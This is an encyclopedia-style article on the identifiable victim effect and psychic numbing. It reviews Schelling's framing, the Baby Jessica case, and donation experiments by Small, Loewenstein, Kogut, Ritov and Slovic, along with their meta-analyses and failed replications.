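# Identifiable victims and statistical harms in moral and political response

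## Named victims, statistical victims and losses spread across everyone

The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency of people to do more for a known person in danger than for others who have some chance of facing the same danger. Economists raised the issue in the 1960s while working out how much governments should spend to prevent deaths. Psychologists began testing the effect systematically in the 1990s, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is a mistake. The effect is relevant to any harm that takes the form of a risk or is spread in small shares across many people, such as air pollution, errors in government software and, on some accounts, a gradual loss of human influence to AI.

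An identified victim is a particular person already known, or already determined, to be the one harmed or in danger. A statistical victim is one of the people a risk will probably harm, when nobody can say in advance, and sometimes even afterwards, who they are. A thinly spread harm is divided among so many people that no one's share is large, though the total may be.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the standard version of the contrast between named and statistical victims in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that the post office would be "swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". He then imagined a report that the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline without a sales tax, causing a "barely perceptible increase in preventable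 deaths". He expected few people to cry over that or write a cheque. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with the passage, which has become the usual starting point for discussing the contrast.

Schelling, who was writing about public spending, offered the girl as an illustration and reported no data about her. According to Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014), earlier attempts to price a life drew on engineering trade-offs in dams and aircraft and on the judgement of politicians and generals, whereas Schelling proposed looking at how ordinary consumers respond to the risks they meet. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, credits Schelling's essay with the term "value of statistical life" and with the move from thinking about individual lives to thinking about risks. The method does not extend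 to cases like the girl's, because once everyone knows who will die, people stop reasoning as they do about small risks. Readers usually miss that the operation would give the girl only a few months, while better hospitals might give some patients decades. The tax that would pay for the hospitals is also a small loss spread over every shopper in the state.

The standard real case came nineteen years later, on 14 October 1987, when eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure fell into an abandoned well in Midland, Texas. She was stuck 22 feet down, and rescuers needed 58 hours to get her out (Waxman, 2017, *Baby Jessica's Rescue from a Well Capped Off a Terrifying Week*). On the Friday of the rescue, there was also a record fall in the stock market and a missile attack on a US-flagged tanker in the Persian Gulf, but two Los Angeles television stations still broke into their schedules all day with news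 from the well (Los Angeles Times, *Texas Drama*). In a Pew survey, 69% of respondents had followed the story very closely, compared with 54% for the death of Princess Diana ten years later (Pew Research Center, *Attention to Personal Tragedy and Major Celebrity Stories*).

Strangers sent money, but accounts differ on the amount and purpose. Jenni and Loewenstein report over $700,000, received in the months after the rescue. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, give the same figure but say the money was sent for the rescue effort. Waxman, citing *People* magazine, gives $1.2 million, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Epilogue to '87 Rescue Saga* (2011) reported a trust fund of up to $800,000 that became available to her at 25. The timing matters more than the total, because gifts that arrived after Jessica was out of the well could not have saved her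 life. They measure sympathy for a child rather than what the public would pay for a rescue. Small and Loewenstein add that the same donations, spent on preventive care, might have saved hundreds of children. Their point would hold with a much smaller number, but the number itself deserves little trust because they show no calculation, and saving even two hundred children would mean spending only $3,500 per life.

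Jessica's case is also a poor test of why people cared. Experts interviewed by the Los Angeles Times about the public's interest cited her helplessness, her blamelessness, the suspense, and a problem that was easy to understand and had an obvious solution. Any of these could have held an audience even if viewers hadn't known her name. She was also an outlier. Many other identifiable children were in danger in October 1987, and the public sent them nothing. In 1997, Pew Research Center's *Survey Findings* described her as the only other individual who had ranked with Princess Diana in news interest.

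### Four contrasts under one label

Jessica differed from a statistical victim in at least four ways. People knew who she was, she was the only victim, she would almost certainly die without rescue, and she stood to lose everything. Discussions of the effect often treat these as a single difference, although each can vary independently.

Identification comes in degrees. A donor may know a child's face and story, only her name, or only that a charity has already picked somebody. Small and Loewenstein work with the weakest form. They count a family as identified once a housing charity has chosen it, even though the donor never learns which family it is, and as statistical until then.

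Whether victims are identified is separate from how many there are. A passenger list identifies 120 people on an aircraft, just as a birth certificate identifies one person. Cryder and Loewenstein, in *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*, list two comparisons under the label "identified victim", one between a single victim and a group, and the other between a victim already determined and one not yet determined. One reason to keep these comparisons separate is that Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, found that identifying details raised contributions for a single victim but made essentially no difference for a group.

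Whether a victim can be identified is separate from whether the death is certain. In one scenario by Jenni and Loewenstein, a distributor has sold poisoned yogurts to ten of about a thousand customers. Ten people will die unless somebody traces them, but nobody knows which ten. In another, park rangers have a particular hiker's route on file and suspect that he will drink from a contaminated spring, so the victim is known but his death is only a possibility.

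The size of each person's loss has received the least attention of the four. Jenni and Loewenstein studied only deaths, as did Schelling, so their work does not show what happens when a million people each lose a little.

### Jenni and Loewenstein's test of four causes

Until 1997, writers had mostly asserted the effect. Jenni and Loewenstein then proposed four possible causes, which partly overlap with the contrasts above.

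- Vividness. News coverage supplies pictures, tearful parents and live footage, and people may respond to the detail. Schelling had written that "the more we know, the more we care."
- Certainty. Most people would rather take an even chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure. If they treat deaths in the same way, a certain death will weigh more than an uncertain one with the same expected toll.
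- Share of the reference group, meaning the population against which one counts the victims. If 120 people will die in air crashes this year, they are 120 among millions of flyers. Once a particular plane has gone down, they are 120 out of 120.
- Timing. People judge a rescue *ex post*, after the event that created the danger, and a safety measure *ex ante*, before it. After the event, questions of blame and responsibility press harder.

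Their first study tested paired scenarios on 127 people, mostly students and shoppers. One group rated the scenarios separately, without knowing what the comparison was. The other group saw each pair side by side and could answer that both mattered equally. If a preference appears in the separate ratings but disappears in the side-by-side comparison, people probably hold it without endorsing it. The table shows how many respondents favoured the version predicted to attract more concern, favoured the other version, or rated the two equally.

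| Version predicted to attract more concern | Separate ratings: favoured / opposite / equal | Side by side: favoured / opposite / equal |
|---|---|---|
| Crash victim described, not anonymous | 8 / 13 / 64 | 4 / 1 / 35 |
| Ten certain deaths, not ten expected deaths | 26 / 6 / 54 | 11 / 8 / 19 |
| Saving 25 of 25, not 25 of 50,000 | 44 / 13 / 29 | 21 / 3 / 17 |
| Acting after exposure to a pesticide, not before | 12 / 24 / 50 | 7 / 9 / 25 |

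Only the share of the reference group affected people's responses in both conditions. Certainty affected the separate ratings, but its effect weakened in the open comparison. Vividness had no detectable effect, and on timing the separate ratings leaned towards prevention, the reverse of the prediction. In every row but one, the most common answer was that the two cases mattered equally, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is a universal habit of mind.

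The second study, with 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport, first tested whether the effect existed. Respondents imagined themselves as a hospital administrator who refuses funding, after which a child dies of lead poisoning. In one version, the child was already in hospital and the refused treatment had a 0.1% chance of working. In the other, the administrator had refused to fund a screening programme for the whole community, where the chance that any child would meet a fatal dose was also 0.1%. People felt more responsible for the child in hospital, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was clear, but this test measured anticipated guilt, not money or effort.

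Jenni and Loewenstein tested the four causes again with better scenarios. They wrote news stories about a man or woman trapped under a collapsed garage, some with a full description and some with a photograph as well, and asked whether to close a nearby freeway to protect the victim. The details had no consistent effect on support. It also made no difference whether yearly deaths from plastic wrapping varied narrowly or widely around 100, or whether the hiker had already reached the contaminated area. The results for the reference group again went in the predicted direction. Respondents gave a footbridge that would save two pedestrians a year the highest priority when they read that these were two of the four people killed at that junction, lower priority when they were two of 112 in the region, and the lowest when they were two of 1,700 in the state.

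The data supported one of the four causes, and Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether "percentage of reference group saved effect" would be a more accurate name. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The footbridge result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06). Both tests of the idea concerned traffic deaths, and as Jenni and Loewenstein concede of the first, a scheme that saves 25 out of 25 may sound more effective or more believable than one that saves 25 out of 50,000. The people who would die in the traffic scenarios were also unidentified, so the answers show that concentrating a risk raises concern about *unnamed* victims. It is an inference that the same explanation applies to Jessica, whom Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, describe as one victim out of one. Small and Loewenstein doubted that the proportion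 saved fully explained the effect, and in later experiments they found that people gave more to a recipient who had already been chosen, even when the size of the group stayed the same.

The cause of the stronger response to identifiable victims matters for policy because some causes are easier to defend than others. If vividness drives the response, a government that follows it distributes aid according to what television producers choose to show. If the proportion of a reference group at risk drives it, the response depends heavily on how someone describes the problem. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population with one to which everyone is susceptible and which kills one in ten. Both kill the same number of people, so it is hard to see why the first should have a stronger claim on the budget. They make a partial exception for groups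 that exist independently of how the problem is described, such as a family or a small town.

### A miner, a pollutant and a $20 charge

Three cases illustrate the differences between these kinds of harm. In the first, a miner is trapped underground and will die unless a crew digs him out. In the second, a factory releases a pollutant that gives each of a million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. In the third, a billing practice costs each of those million people $20.

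| Case | Can anyone name those harmed? | Number harmed | Chance of harm to each | Loss to each person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | Yes | 1 | Near certain without rescue | His life |
| Pollutant | No | About 10 | 1 in 100,000 | His or her life |
| Charge | Yes, from the billing records | 1,000,000 | Certain | $20 |

The pollutant kills ten people on average, since 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10. If the individual risks are independent, the toll will almost always fall between 4 and 17, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. Some deaths are therefore about as certain as the miner's. But nobody can name the victims beforehand, and it may never be possible to name them. Suppose the pollutant causes a cancer that would have killed 190 of the million anyway. Two hundred now die, and if the tumours look alike, no doctor can identify the extra ten. Each bereaved family knows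 only that there is a 1 in 20 chance that the factory was to blame.

If Jenni and Loewenstein are right, the pollutant draws less attention for a second reason, which is that ten in a million is a tiny share. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* contains a similar case, in which a programme saves ten "statistical" lives by cutting the risk to each of 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000. The number of lives is the same, but the share is ten times larger. A campaigner who found that nearly all the pollutant's danger fell on one downwind district of that size could therefore draw more attention to the victims without naming any of them.

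The $20 charge fails to attract concern for a different reason, which is that each customer loses so little. The company could list everyone who lost money, and their losses are certain and total $20 million. Yet a customer who learns of the charge may shrug, and possibly none of the million would call themselves a victim. A photograph and a life story would add little, since the story would be about $20. But the same $20 matters more to a customer who cannot cover the rent, so an equal charge can hide a few serious losses. Small losses can also add up for the same person. Fifty such practices would cost each customer $1,000, even if no single one were worth a complaint.

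The method Schelling started also lets economists compare the pollutant and the charge in dollars. If each of the million people would pay $20 to be rid of the pollutant, together they would pay $20 million to prevent ten expected deaths, or $2 million per death. Economists call that figure the value of a statistical life. It puts a dollar value on preventing deaths whose victims no one can name, but it does not settle the moral question of whether tiny losses of money to many people can outweigh a death.

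### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments on donations and persuasion randomly assign people to read about different kinds of victim, so researchers can attribute differences in response to the wording, allowing for chance. The stakes are usually low. Small and Loewenstein's donors had $5 to give or keep, and a single decision by a passer-by is weak evidence about what a legislature does over ten years. Government decision rules are closer evidence of long-term policy because they record what a state has committed to pay to reduce a risk or treat a patient. They don't record what officials do when a particular patient reaches the front page, and they seldom include the reasons for the state's commitments.

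Campaign histories, lawsuits and official inquiries deal with real harms but don't allow a clean comparison. A historian can establish that a law followed a named victim's case, but not whether it would have passed without her. Courts usually require plaintiffs to show an injury of their own, so they mostly rule on harms for which an injured party has come forward. Inquiries often leave the fullest record of who knew what and when, but governments tend to open them after victims have made themselves heard, so there is little record of harms whose victims never did.

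Philosophers cannot measure the identifiable victim effect by argument, but they can ask whether any gap in how people treat named and statistical victims is an error or a reasonable response to a person whose whole life is at stake. There is no completed case of humans gradually losing influence to AI, so the evidence consists of argument, early signs and comparison with older harms whose victims took a long time to identify.

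## Donation experiments with named and unnamed victims

When a charity describes a victim, donors may respond to details such as a girl's age or face rather than to the fact that she is a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

### Already chosen or still to be chosen

Their laboratory experiment adapted the "dictator game", in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. Students at Carnegie Mellon University sat in cubicles facing away from each other, each with $10 in paper tokens and a number from 1 to 10. They then drew cards, and half of them had to hand their tokens back. Each student who had kept the $10 could give some of it to one who had lost it. In one condition, givers drew the recipient's number just before deciding how much to give, and in the other they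 drew it just afterwards. Givers learned nothing about the person from the number and never found out who it was.

Givers who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and those who had yet to draw gave $2.12. The share who gave nothing was similar in the two groups (15% and 19%). The gap came from the size of the gifts, since 46% of those who had drawn gave at least half of their money, compared with 19% of the others.

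In the field experiment, 234 people at Pittsburgh airport, shopping centres and other public places filled in an unrelated survey for $5 and then read a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letter described four unnamed families, including a single mother living with three small children and her disabled father. Half of the letters said that the charity had already decided which family would get the next house, and half said that it would decide later. Gifts averaged $2.93 when the charity had decided and $2.33 when it had not, and the share of people who gave something was also higher (69.5% against 56.9%).

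These two experiments isolate the effect of identification better than any of the later ones, but their evidence is weak. The difference in the Habitat gifts barely reached statistical significance (p = .05). In the laboratory experiment, Small and Loewenstein randomised whole sessions of students but analysed each giver as independent, which overstates the evidence if something about a session affected everyone in it. Donors may also trust a charity more when it has already picked a family, or think that family more deserving. Small and Loewenstein asked 42 students about these possibilities, but a survey that small would miss a modest difference in trust.

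### One sick child or eight

Kogut and Ritov added the personal details back one at a time. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University to read about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a drug. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in total in both cases, and the money would save all of the children or none. Jenni and Loewenstein's favoured explanation, the share of the group saved, therefore could not explain any difference between donations for one child and for eight. Some students read no personal details, while others read the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph. The table gives the average amount, in shekels, that students said they would contribute.

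| Details about the victims | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and photograph | 83.90 | 43.48 |

Pledges in the left-hand column nearly double from top to bottom, though unevenly, while those in the right-hand column hardly change. Only the child with a photograph drew reliably larger pledges than the anonymous child. Adding only a name seemed to raise pledges and adding only an age seemed to lower them, but either difference could be chance, because a typical condition had only about 30 students and in most conditions the standard deviation was larger than the average pledge. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that a name makes people give more, even though it is the one people most often cite for it.

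The pledges were also hypothetical, but Kogut and Ritov reported the same main finding in a third experiment with real contributions. In their second experiment, they measured the emotions of 112 students, and distress was highest among those who read about a single identified child.

### The girl from Mali

The best-known demonstration comes from a 2007 paper by Small and colleagues. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for a survey about technology, then handed them a letter from Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and said any money would go to her. The other gave statistics, such as three million children short of food in Malawi and more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food aid. On average, people gave $2.83 when the letter was about Rokia and $1.17 when it gave statistics.

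Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as the example. Those participants gave Rokia only $1.36, while gifts to statistical victims were almost unchanged at $1.26. The lesson led people to treat the two appeals more consistently, but mainly by reducing gifts to Rokia, so the average gift across both appeals fell by about a third, from $2.00 to $1.31.

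Small and colleagues tested whether readers had taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to identified victims. They told some of 99 new participants that people give more to identified victims, and others that people give less to statistical ones. The wording made no detectable difference, and average gifts in all four conditions were between $1.00 and $1.43.

Two further experiments left out the lesson. In the first, with 159 people, Rokia alone raised an average of $2.38 per person, the statistics alone raised $1.14, and the two together raised $1.43, so adding facts about the wider famine removed most of her advantage. In the last experiment, 165 people either solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings before seeing the appeal. Gifts to Rokia averaged $2.34 after the questions about feelings and $1.19 after the arithmetic, while gifts to statistical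 victims averaged about $1.50 in both groups.

Small and colleagues argued that money for one poster child may be badly spent but that people might give less in total without her, so they did not conclude that charities should stop using poster children. That defence works only if the effect is real and reasonably large. It also concerns a stronger claim than the 2003 experiments tested. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, calls a preference weak when the competing projects are equally efficient and strong when they are not. By that definition, a preference for a family already picked over one still to be picked is weak, while the preference for giving to Jessica's family was strong.

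### Sympathy, responsibility and anger

The usual explanation is sympathy: people respond to a particular child with quick emotion, but to a statistic with slower calculation. On this account, arithmetic or a lecture can reduce the sympathy people feel for Rokia, but they feel little for statistical victims in the first place, so there is little to reduce.

The direct evidence for this is weaker than the pattern of gifts suggests. Small and colleagues asked the 121 people in their first experiment how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and whether they had a moral duty to help. People who saw Rokia did not give significantly stronger answers than people who saw the statistics. Feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among people who saw her without the lesson (.55, against .33 to .39 in the other conditions), which Small and colleagues call "suggestive".

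People may also feel personally responsible for someone once they know the person exists. Jenni and Loewenstein's imagined hospital administrators felt more responsible for a child already in the ward, and in 2015 Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström reported that feelings of responsibility accounted for the identified victim's advantage. In *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) proposed that identification and the number of victims work through different mental processes. If they are right, evidence against one effect need not count against the other.

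A similar result for wrongdoers made the emotional account more attractive. Small and Loewenstein reported in 2005 that people punish a wrongdoer more harshly once somebody has determined who it is, even when that tells them nothing useful about the person. In their analysis, anger produced the effect, as sympathy was supposed to do for victims. This suggests that identification strengthens whatever emotion people already feel, rather than simply making them kinder. But the result comes from the same two researchers, and *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* is still a plan for new experiments, with no results yet.

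### What a correlation of .05 is worth in money

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims in a meta-analysis, a pooled estimate from many studies. The average effect was r = .05. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing which appeal people saw tells you nothing about how much they gave. With two groups of equal size, the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is

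2r / √(1 − r²), which for r = .05 is 0.10.

In the $5 experiments, the standard deviation of individual gifts was about $2, so r = .05 corresponds to a difference of about 20 cents in the average gift. The effects in the original experiments were far larger. The r values below are approximate, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The value for Rokia is the roughest because Small and colleagues did not report a separate standard deviation for the comparison group.

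| Experiment | Victim identified | Victim not identified | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | $3.42 | $2.12 | .28 |
| Small and Loewenstein, Habitat letter | $2.93 | $2.33 | .13 |
| Kogut and Ritov, one child, photograph or no details | 83.90 shekels | 47.17 shekels | .26 |
| Small and colleagues, Rokia or statistics, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 | .4 |

An r of .05 accounts for only a quarter of one per cent of the variation in gifts, but twenty cents on top of $1.17 is 17% more money, which most charities would want. So it matters a good deal whether the true figure is .05 or zero.

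Lee and Feeley's average effect was only just distinguishable from zero (95% interval .003 to .10). It was .10, or about 40 cents in the $5 experiments, when the identified victim was a single person, and −.09 when the identified victims were a group, though the group figure could be due to chance. Lee and Feeley also checked whether journals had published the successful experiments and left out the failures, and found no serious problem.

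Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same data and disagreed. In a signed peer review, Gilad Feldman summarises their reanalysis as showing evidence of publication bias and, after correcting for it, no effect. The corrected average was r = .002, which is less than one cent in the $5 experiments. They calculated that the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Publication bias can greatly inflate results in small studies. For example, with 30 people in each condition, a difference has to reach about $1 to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 20 cents and only significant results are published, every published study will overstate it at least fivefold.

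Such corrections rest on assumptions about missing studies. The results of the large studies in the pool don't depend on those assumptions, and they are consistent with the corrected figure. Feldman points out that the three studies with the most statistical power all found effects close to zero, including one with 12,802 participants and r = .004. A study that large can rule out a correlation of .05, but only for the appeal and donors it tested. Lee and Feeley excluded Small and Loewenstein's 2003 experiments because the target was not a victim in their sense, so neither the average nor its correction bears directly on whether people give more to a recipient who has already been chosen.

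### Attempts to repeat the results

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) also ran a new version of the experiment by Small and colleagues and found no support for the effect. They estimated that identification explained none of the variation in gifts, with an interval that reached 0.3%. The original difference between Rokia and the statistics explained roughly 16%, far above this interval. Lee and Feeley's average corresponds to 0.25%, which falls just inside it.

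Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment in a preregistered replication, meaning that they published their methods and planned analysis before collecting data. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions, against 112 students in the original. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and a photograph, and said how much of an imagined $5 they would give. Identifying the children made no detectable difference to the amount, whether there was one child or eight. It also did not change how distressed, sympathetic or responsible people said they felt, except when the children were Russian. Participants offered less to children described as Russian than to those described as American.

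Feldman co-authored both replications and the reanalysis, so the three are not independent. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), working separately at the University of Michigan, had already reached a similar result in *The elusive power of the individual victim*. They noticed that Rokia's letter differed from the statistical one in four ways besides the number of victims. It had a photograph, told a story instead of listing facts, explained how the money would help, and was only about a child, while the statistics included adults. Any of these differences might have produced the extra $1.66.

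In one of their two experiments, Hart and colleagues varied a text only by replacing the name "Rokia" with a phrase about girls across Kenya. Each version appeared with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. The 1,085 participants said what they would give to charity if they won $50 in a prize draw. Neither the text nor the picture detectably affected pledges or feelings. The other experiment, with 924 people, compared appeals for one poor mother, five named mothers, millions of mothers, and one mother together with the millions. Pledges did not differ significantly there either. Hart and colleagues also measured support for government aid and found no difference, although earlier work had suggested that individual stories might reduce it.

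In failures like these, the emotional response may never have occurred, but another set of experiments suggests that it can occur without increasing donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports that adding an identified child's picture or story to an appeal made people more emotional, but in three experiments it did not make them willing to donate more. In a fourth, a personal letter from parents to their child, a cancer patient, produced lower pledges than a description of the hospital's work. If this pattern is general, the sympathy account correctly predicts stronger feelings but wrongly assumes that they lead to larger donations.

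### How far the objections to the replications reach

Majumder and colleagues list several reasons why they might have missed a real effect, including that they had slightly distorted the children's photographs to make them harder to recognise. This is a fair worry, because in Kogut and Ritov's data only the version with a photograph did clearly better than the version with an anonymous child. But Hart and colleagues used photographs of three children, pretested for attractiveness and sadness, and still found no effect.

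The replication also capped gifts at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum. The average pledge was about $3 and many people chose the maximum, so the cap could have hidden a difference among people who would have given more. But the replication still detected the lower pledges for Russian children, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is less than half the size of the effect of identification in Kogut and Ritov's first experiment. Small and colleagues also had a $5 limit and still found a large difference.

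Hart and colleagues note that their online participants may have been distracted, which can weaken sympathy, and they dropped 230 people from one experiment for failing attention checks. Those who remained reported stronger feelings and more willingness to volunteer when the mothers in the appeal were American than when they were Kenyan, so they were evidently reading it. Inattention might shrink an effect, but it does not explain well why participants responded to the victims' nationality and not to whether the victims were identified.

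A better objection is that the samples were too small. A study needs about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting r = .05, and neither Hart and colleagues nor Majumder and colleagues had that many. Hart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results are strong evidence against effects as large as those in the original papers, but only weak evidence against a 17% gain for a fundraiser.

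Another objection is that saying what you would give from an imagined $5, or from a prize you will probably not win, costs nothing, whereas participants in Small and colleagues' study gave away real dollar bills. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a study of charts about people in need, let participants donate part of their actual payment because most research on such charts had measured intentions. The objection has some force for the Rokia result but much less for Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. That experiment was itself hypothetical, so a switch from real to imagined money cannot explain why Majumder and colleagues failed to reproduce it.

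Experiments in real fundraising best answer the objection, and they are not encouraging for the effect. Hart and colleagues cite a direct-mail experiment by Lesner and Rasmussen in which responses did not differ between appeals about an identifiable victim and appeals with statistics. A mailing tests the decision charities care about, with donors' own money and no experimenter nearby. But the charity sends both letters to the same kind of household, so the experiment leaves out any difference in how many people each appeal would otherwise reach. In Jessica McClure's case, much of the money may have come in because television brought her story to people no charity had written to.

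Defenders can also fall back on a narrower claim, that identification matters only under certain conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a positive mood did not. Other researchers have proposed that the effect depends on whether the victim belongs to the donor's own group, or on how analytically the donor thinks. Some of these conditions may be real, and the results of Lee and Feeley's studies did vary more than chance would explain. But the more conditions researchers try, the more likely one will appear to matter by accident. Majumder and colleagues tested group membership in their much larger sample, and a single American child still raised no more money than eight did. Mood should be tested in the same way, in a preregistered study with real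 money and several thousand people.

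## How concern changes as the number of victims grows

Comparing responses to one sick child and to eight cannot show whether concern levels off between those two points, or what happens when there are thousands of victims. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, drew curves of concern across the whole range of victim numbers while trying to explain why publics and governments had repeatedly ignored genocide. He used "psychic numbing" to mean the weakening of feeling, and so of action, as the number of victims grows. Robert Jay Lifton had coined the term to describe how rescue workers in Hiroshima turned off their feelings so that they could keep working.

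### Equal value, diminishing value and collapse

Slovic's first curve is a straight line. Every life counts the same, so saving 100 people is worth 100 times as much as saving one. He offers this as a standard for how people might reasonably value lives, not as a description of how they actually value them.

His second curve is a description, and it comes from research on the senses. In some studies of brightness, a light four times as intense as another looks only twice as bright, because the sensation grows with the square root of the intensity. If people valued lives in the same way, the value of saving n people would be

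V(n) = √n.

If the value people place on saving lives grows with the square root of the number saved, the first life adds 1 and the 101st adds √101 − √100, or about 0.05, a twentieth as much. The square root is only an example, and Slovic did not estimate the exponent for lives.

He also saw that this curve could not explain indifference to genocide. Each further death adds less concern, but total concern never falls, so a public that cared about the first victims would care at least as much about a million. He therefore proposed a third curve, on which feeling is strongest for one victim, begins to decline at two and collapses at some larger number. He sketched this curve without giving a formula.

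Scope insensitivity, responding about the same however many victims there are, lies between the second and third curves. The table sets the value of saving one person at 1.

| Claim | Value of saving 100 people | Value per person | Added by the 101st |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Diminishing value (square root) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Scope insensitivity | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Collapse | Less than 1 | Less than 0.01 | Zero or negative |

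The value per person falls in every row but the first, so a finding that donors give less per victim to larger groups does not distinguish between the last three claims. Researchers need to measure the total response. If the total rises ever more slowly as victims are added, value is diminishing. Establishing scope insensitivity requires a study large enough to rule out a modest rise, and establishing collapse requires evidence that the total falls. The literature often blurs these claims, and Cameron and Payne (2011) note in *Escaping Affect* that writers have used "collapse of compassion" both for a decrease and for the mere lack of an increase.

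### Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 or out of 250,000

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, kept the number of lives saved fixed and varied how many were at risk. In two studies, people judged the same intervention more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. For instance, they preferred saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000.

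The square-root curve predicts a preference for saving 4,500 of 11,000 people over saving 4,500 of 250,000 only if people think about the deaths that remain. Cutting deaths from 11,000 to 6,500 lowers the square root by about 24, while cutting them from 250,000 to 245,500 lowers it by less than 5. If people think about the lives saved, both programmes are worth √4,500 and people should be indifferent between them. The preference also fits Jenni and Loewenstein's explanation that people respond to the share of the group saved, which is 41% in the first case and under 2% in the second. The preference is therefore weak evidence for any particular curve.

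In a third study, reported by Slovic, respondents said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Respondents required many more lives to be saved when the disease was more common, though fewer than the 174,000 that would have kept the share the same. Some may have reasoned that the same money should save more lives when a disease is common, because there are more people to save.

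Students' responses in a later experiment by Slovic and others are harder to defend as reasoning. Students who were told that an airport safety measure would save 98% of 150 people at risk supported it more than students who were told it would save 150 people. Support was also higher among students who were told it would save 85% of the 150. A percentage near 100 sounds good by itself, but it is hard to judge how good saving 150 lives is without something to compare it with.

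Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two of the 1997 studies in five rounds, with 4,799 online participants in the United States and Britain. The second study's result replicated both times. The first study's result reversed all three times: participants preferred to save the smaller proportion, and in two of the rounds this effect was about as large as the original or larger. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including whether people see the options together, how they compare them, what they know about the problem and whether they put their own country first. If the direction of the preference depends on these factors, a fixed limit on perception, like the one for brightness, is unlikely to be the whole cause.

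### One child, two children and eight

In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues tested whether the total response falls as the number of victims grows, and whether it starts to fall at the second victim. Swedish students read about Rokia, the girl from Mali in the earlier donation experiments, or a boy called Moussa, or both. Later studies used other children and groups of eight. The table gives average gifts in Swedish kronor.

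| Study | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined gifts, 208 students | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| Real gifts, 168 students | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Real gifts, 107 students who saw every group size | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Imagined gifts, 131 students, unrelated children | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Same 131 students, children from one family | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

Adding a second child reduced imagined gifts by 30% but real gifts by only 12%. Västfjäll and colleagues report the real-money difference as significant, but it is significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a fall and ignores a possible rise. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about .10. The evidence is better in the third row, where the same people responded to every group size. Their gifts fell by about a seventh as the number of children went from one to eight. "Collapse" is a strong word for that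 decline, but the gifts were still far below the square-root curve, on which the gift for eight children would have been about 70 kronor, all the money each student had.

Donations are an imperfect measure of concern, however. A student who has decided to give 20 kronor may give that amount whether the letter shows one child or eight, even if she cares more about the eight. A fixed budget can therefore keep donations flat when concern grows with the number of victims, but it does not explain why donations would fall as that number rises.

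In the family condition, eight children presented as a family drew as much in donations as a single child, which suggests that donors respond to the number of units rather than the number of people. But the family appeared in one photograph and the unrelated children in eight, and students thought the family of eight needed help more. With about 26 students in each condition, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

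Västfjäll and colleagues also asked 559 American students to choose between two responses to a chemical leak. The first carried an even chance of 40 or 60 deaths. The second carried an even chance of 150 deaths or none, and about half of the students chose it. When "none" was replaced with the death of one named engineer, only 34% chose it, although the expected toll rose just from 75 to 75.5. They attribute the drop to the victim being identified. But many students had said they liked the chance that nobody would die, and the engineer's death removed that chance. Testing a version with one unnamed death would have shown whether the drop came from identifying the victim or from losing that chance.

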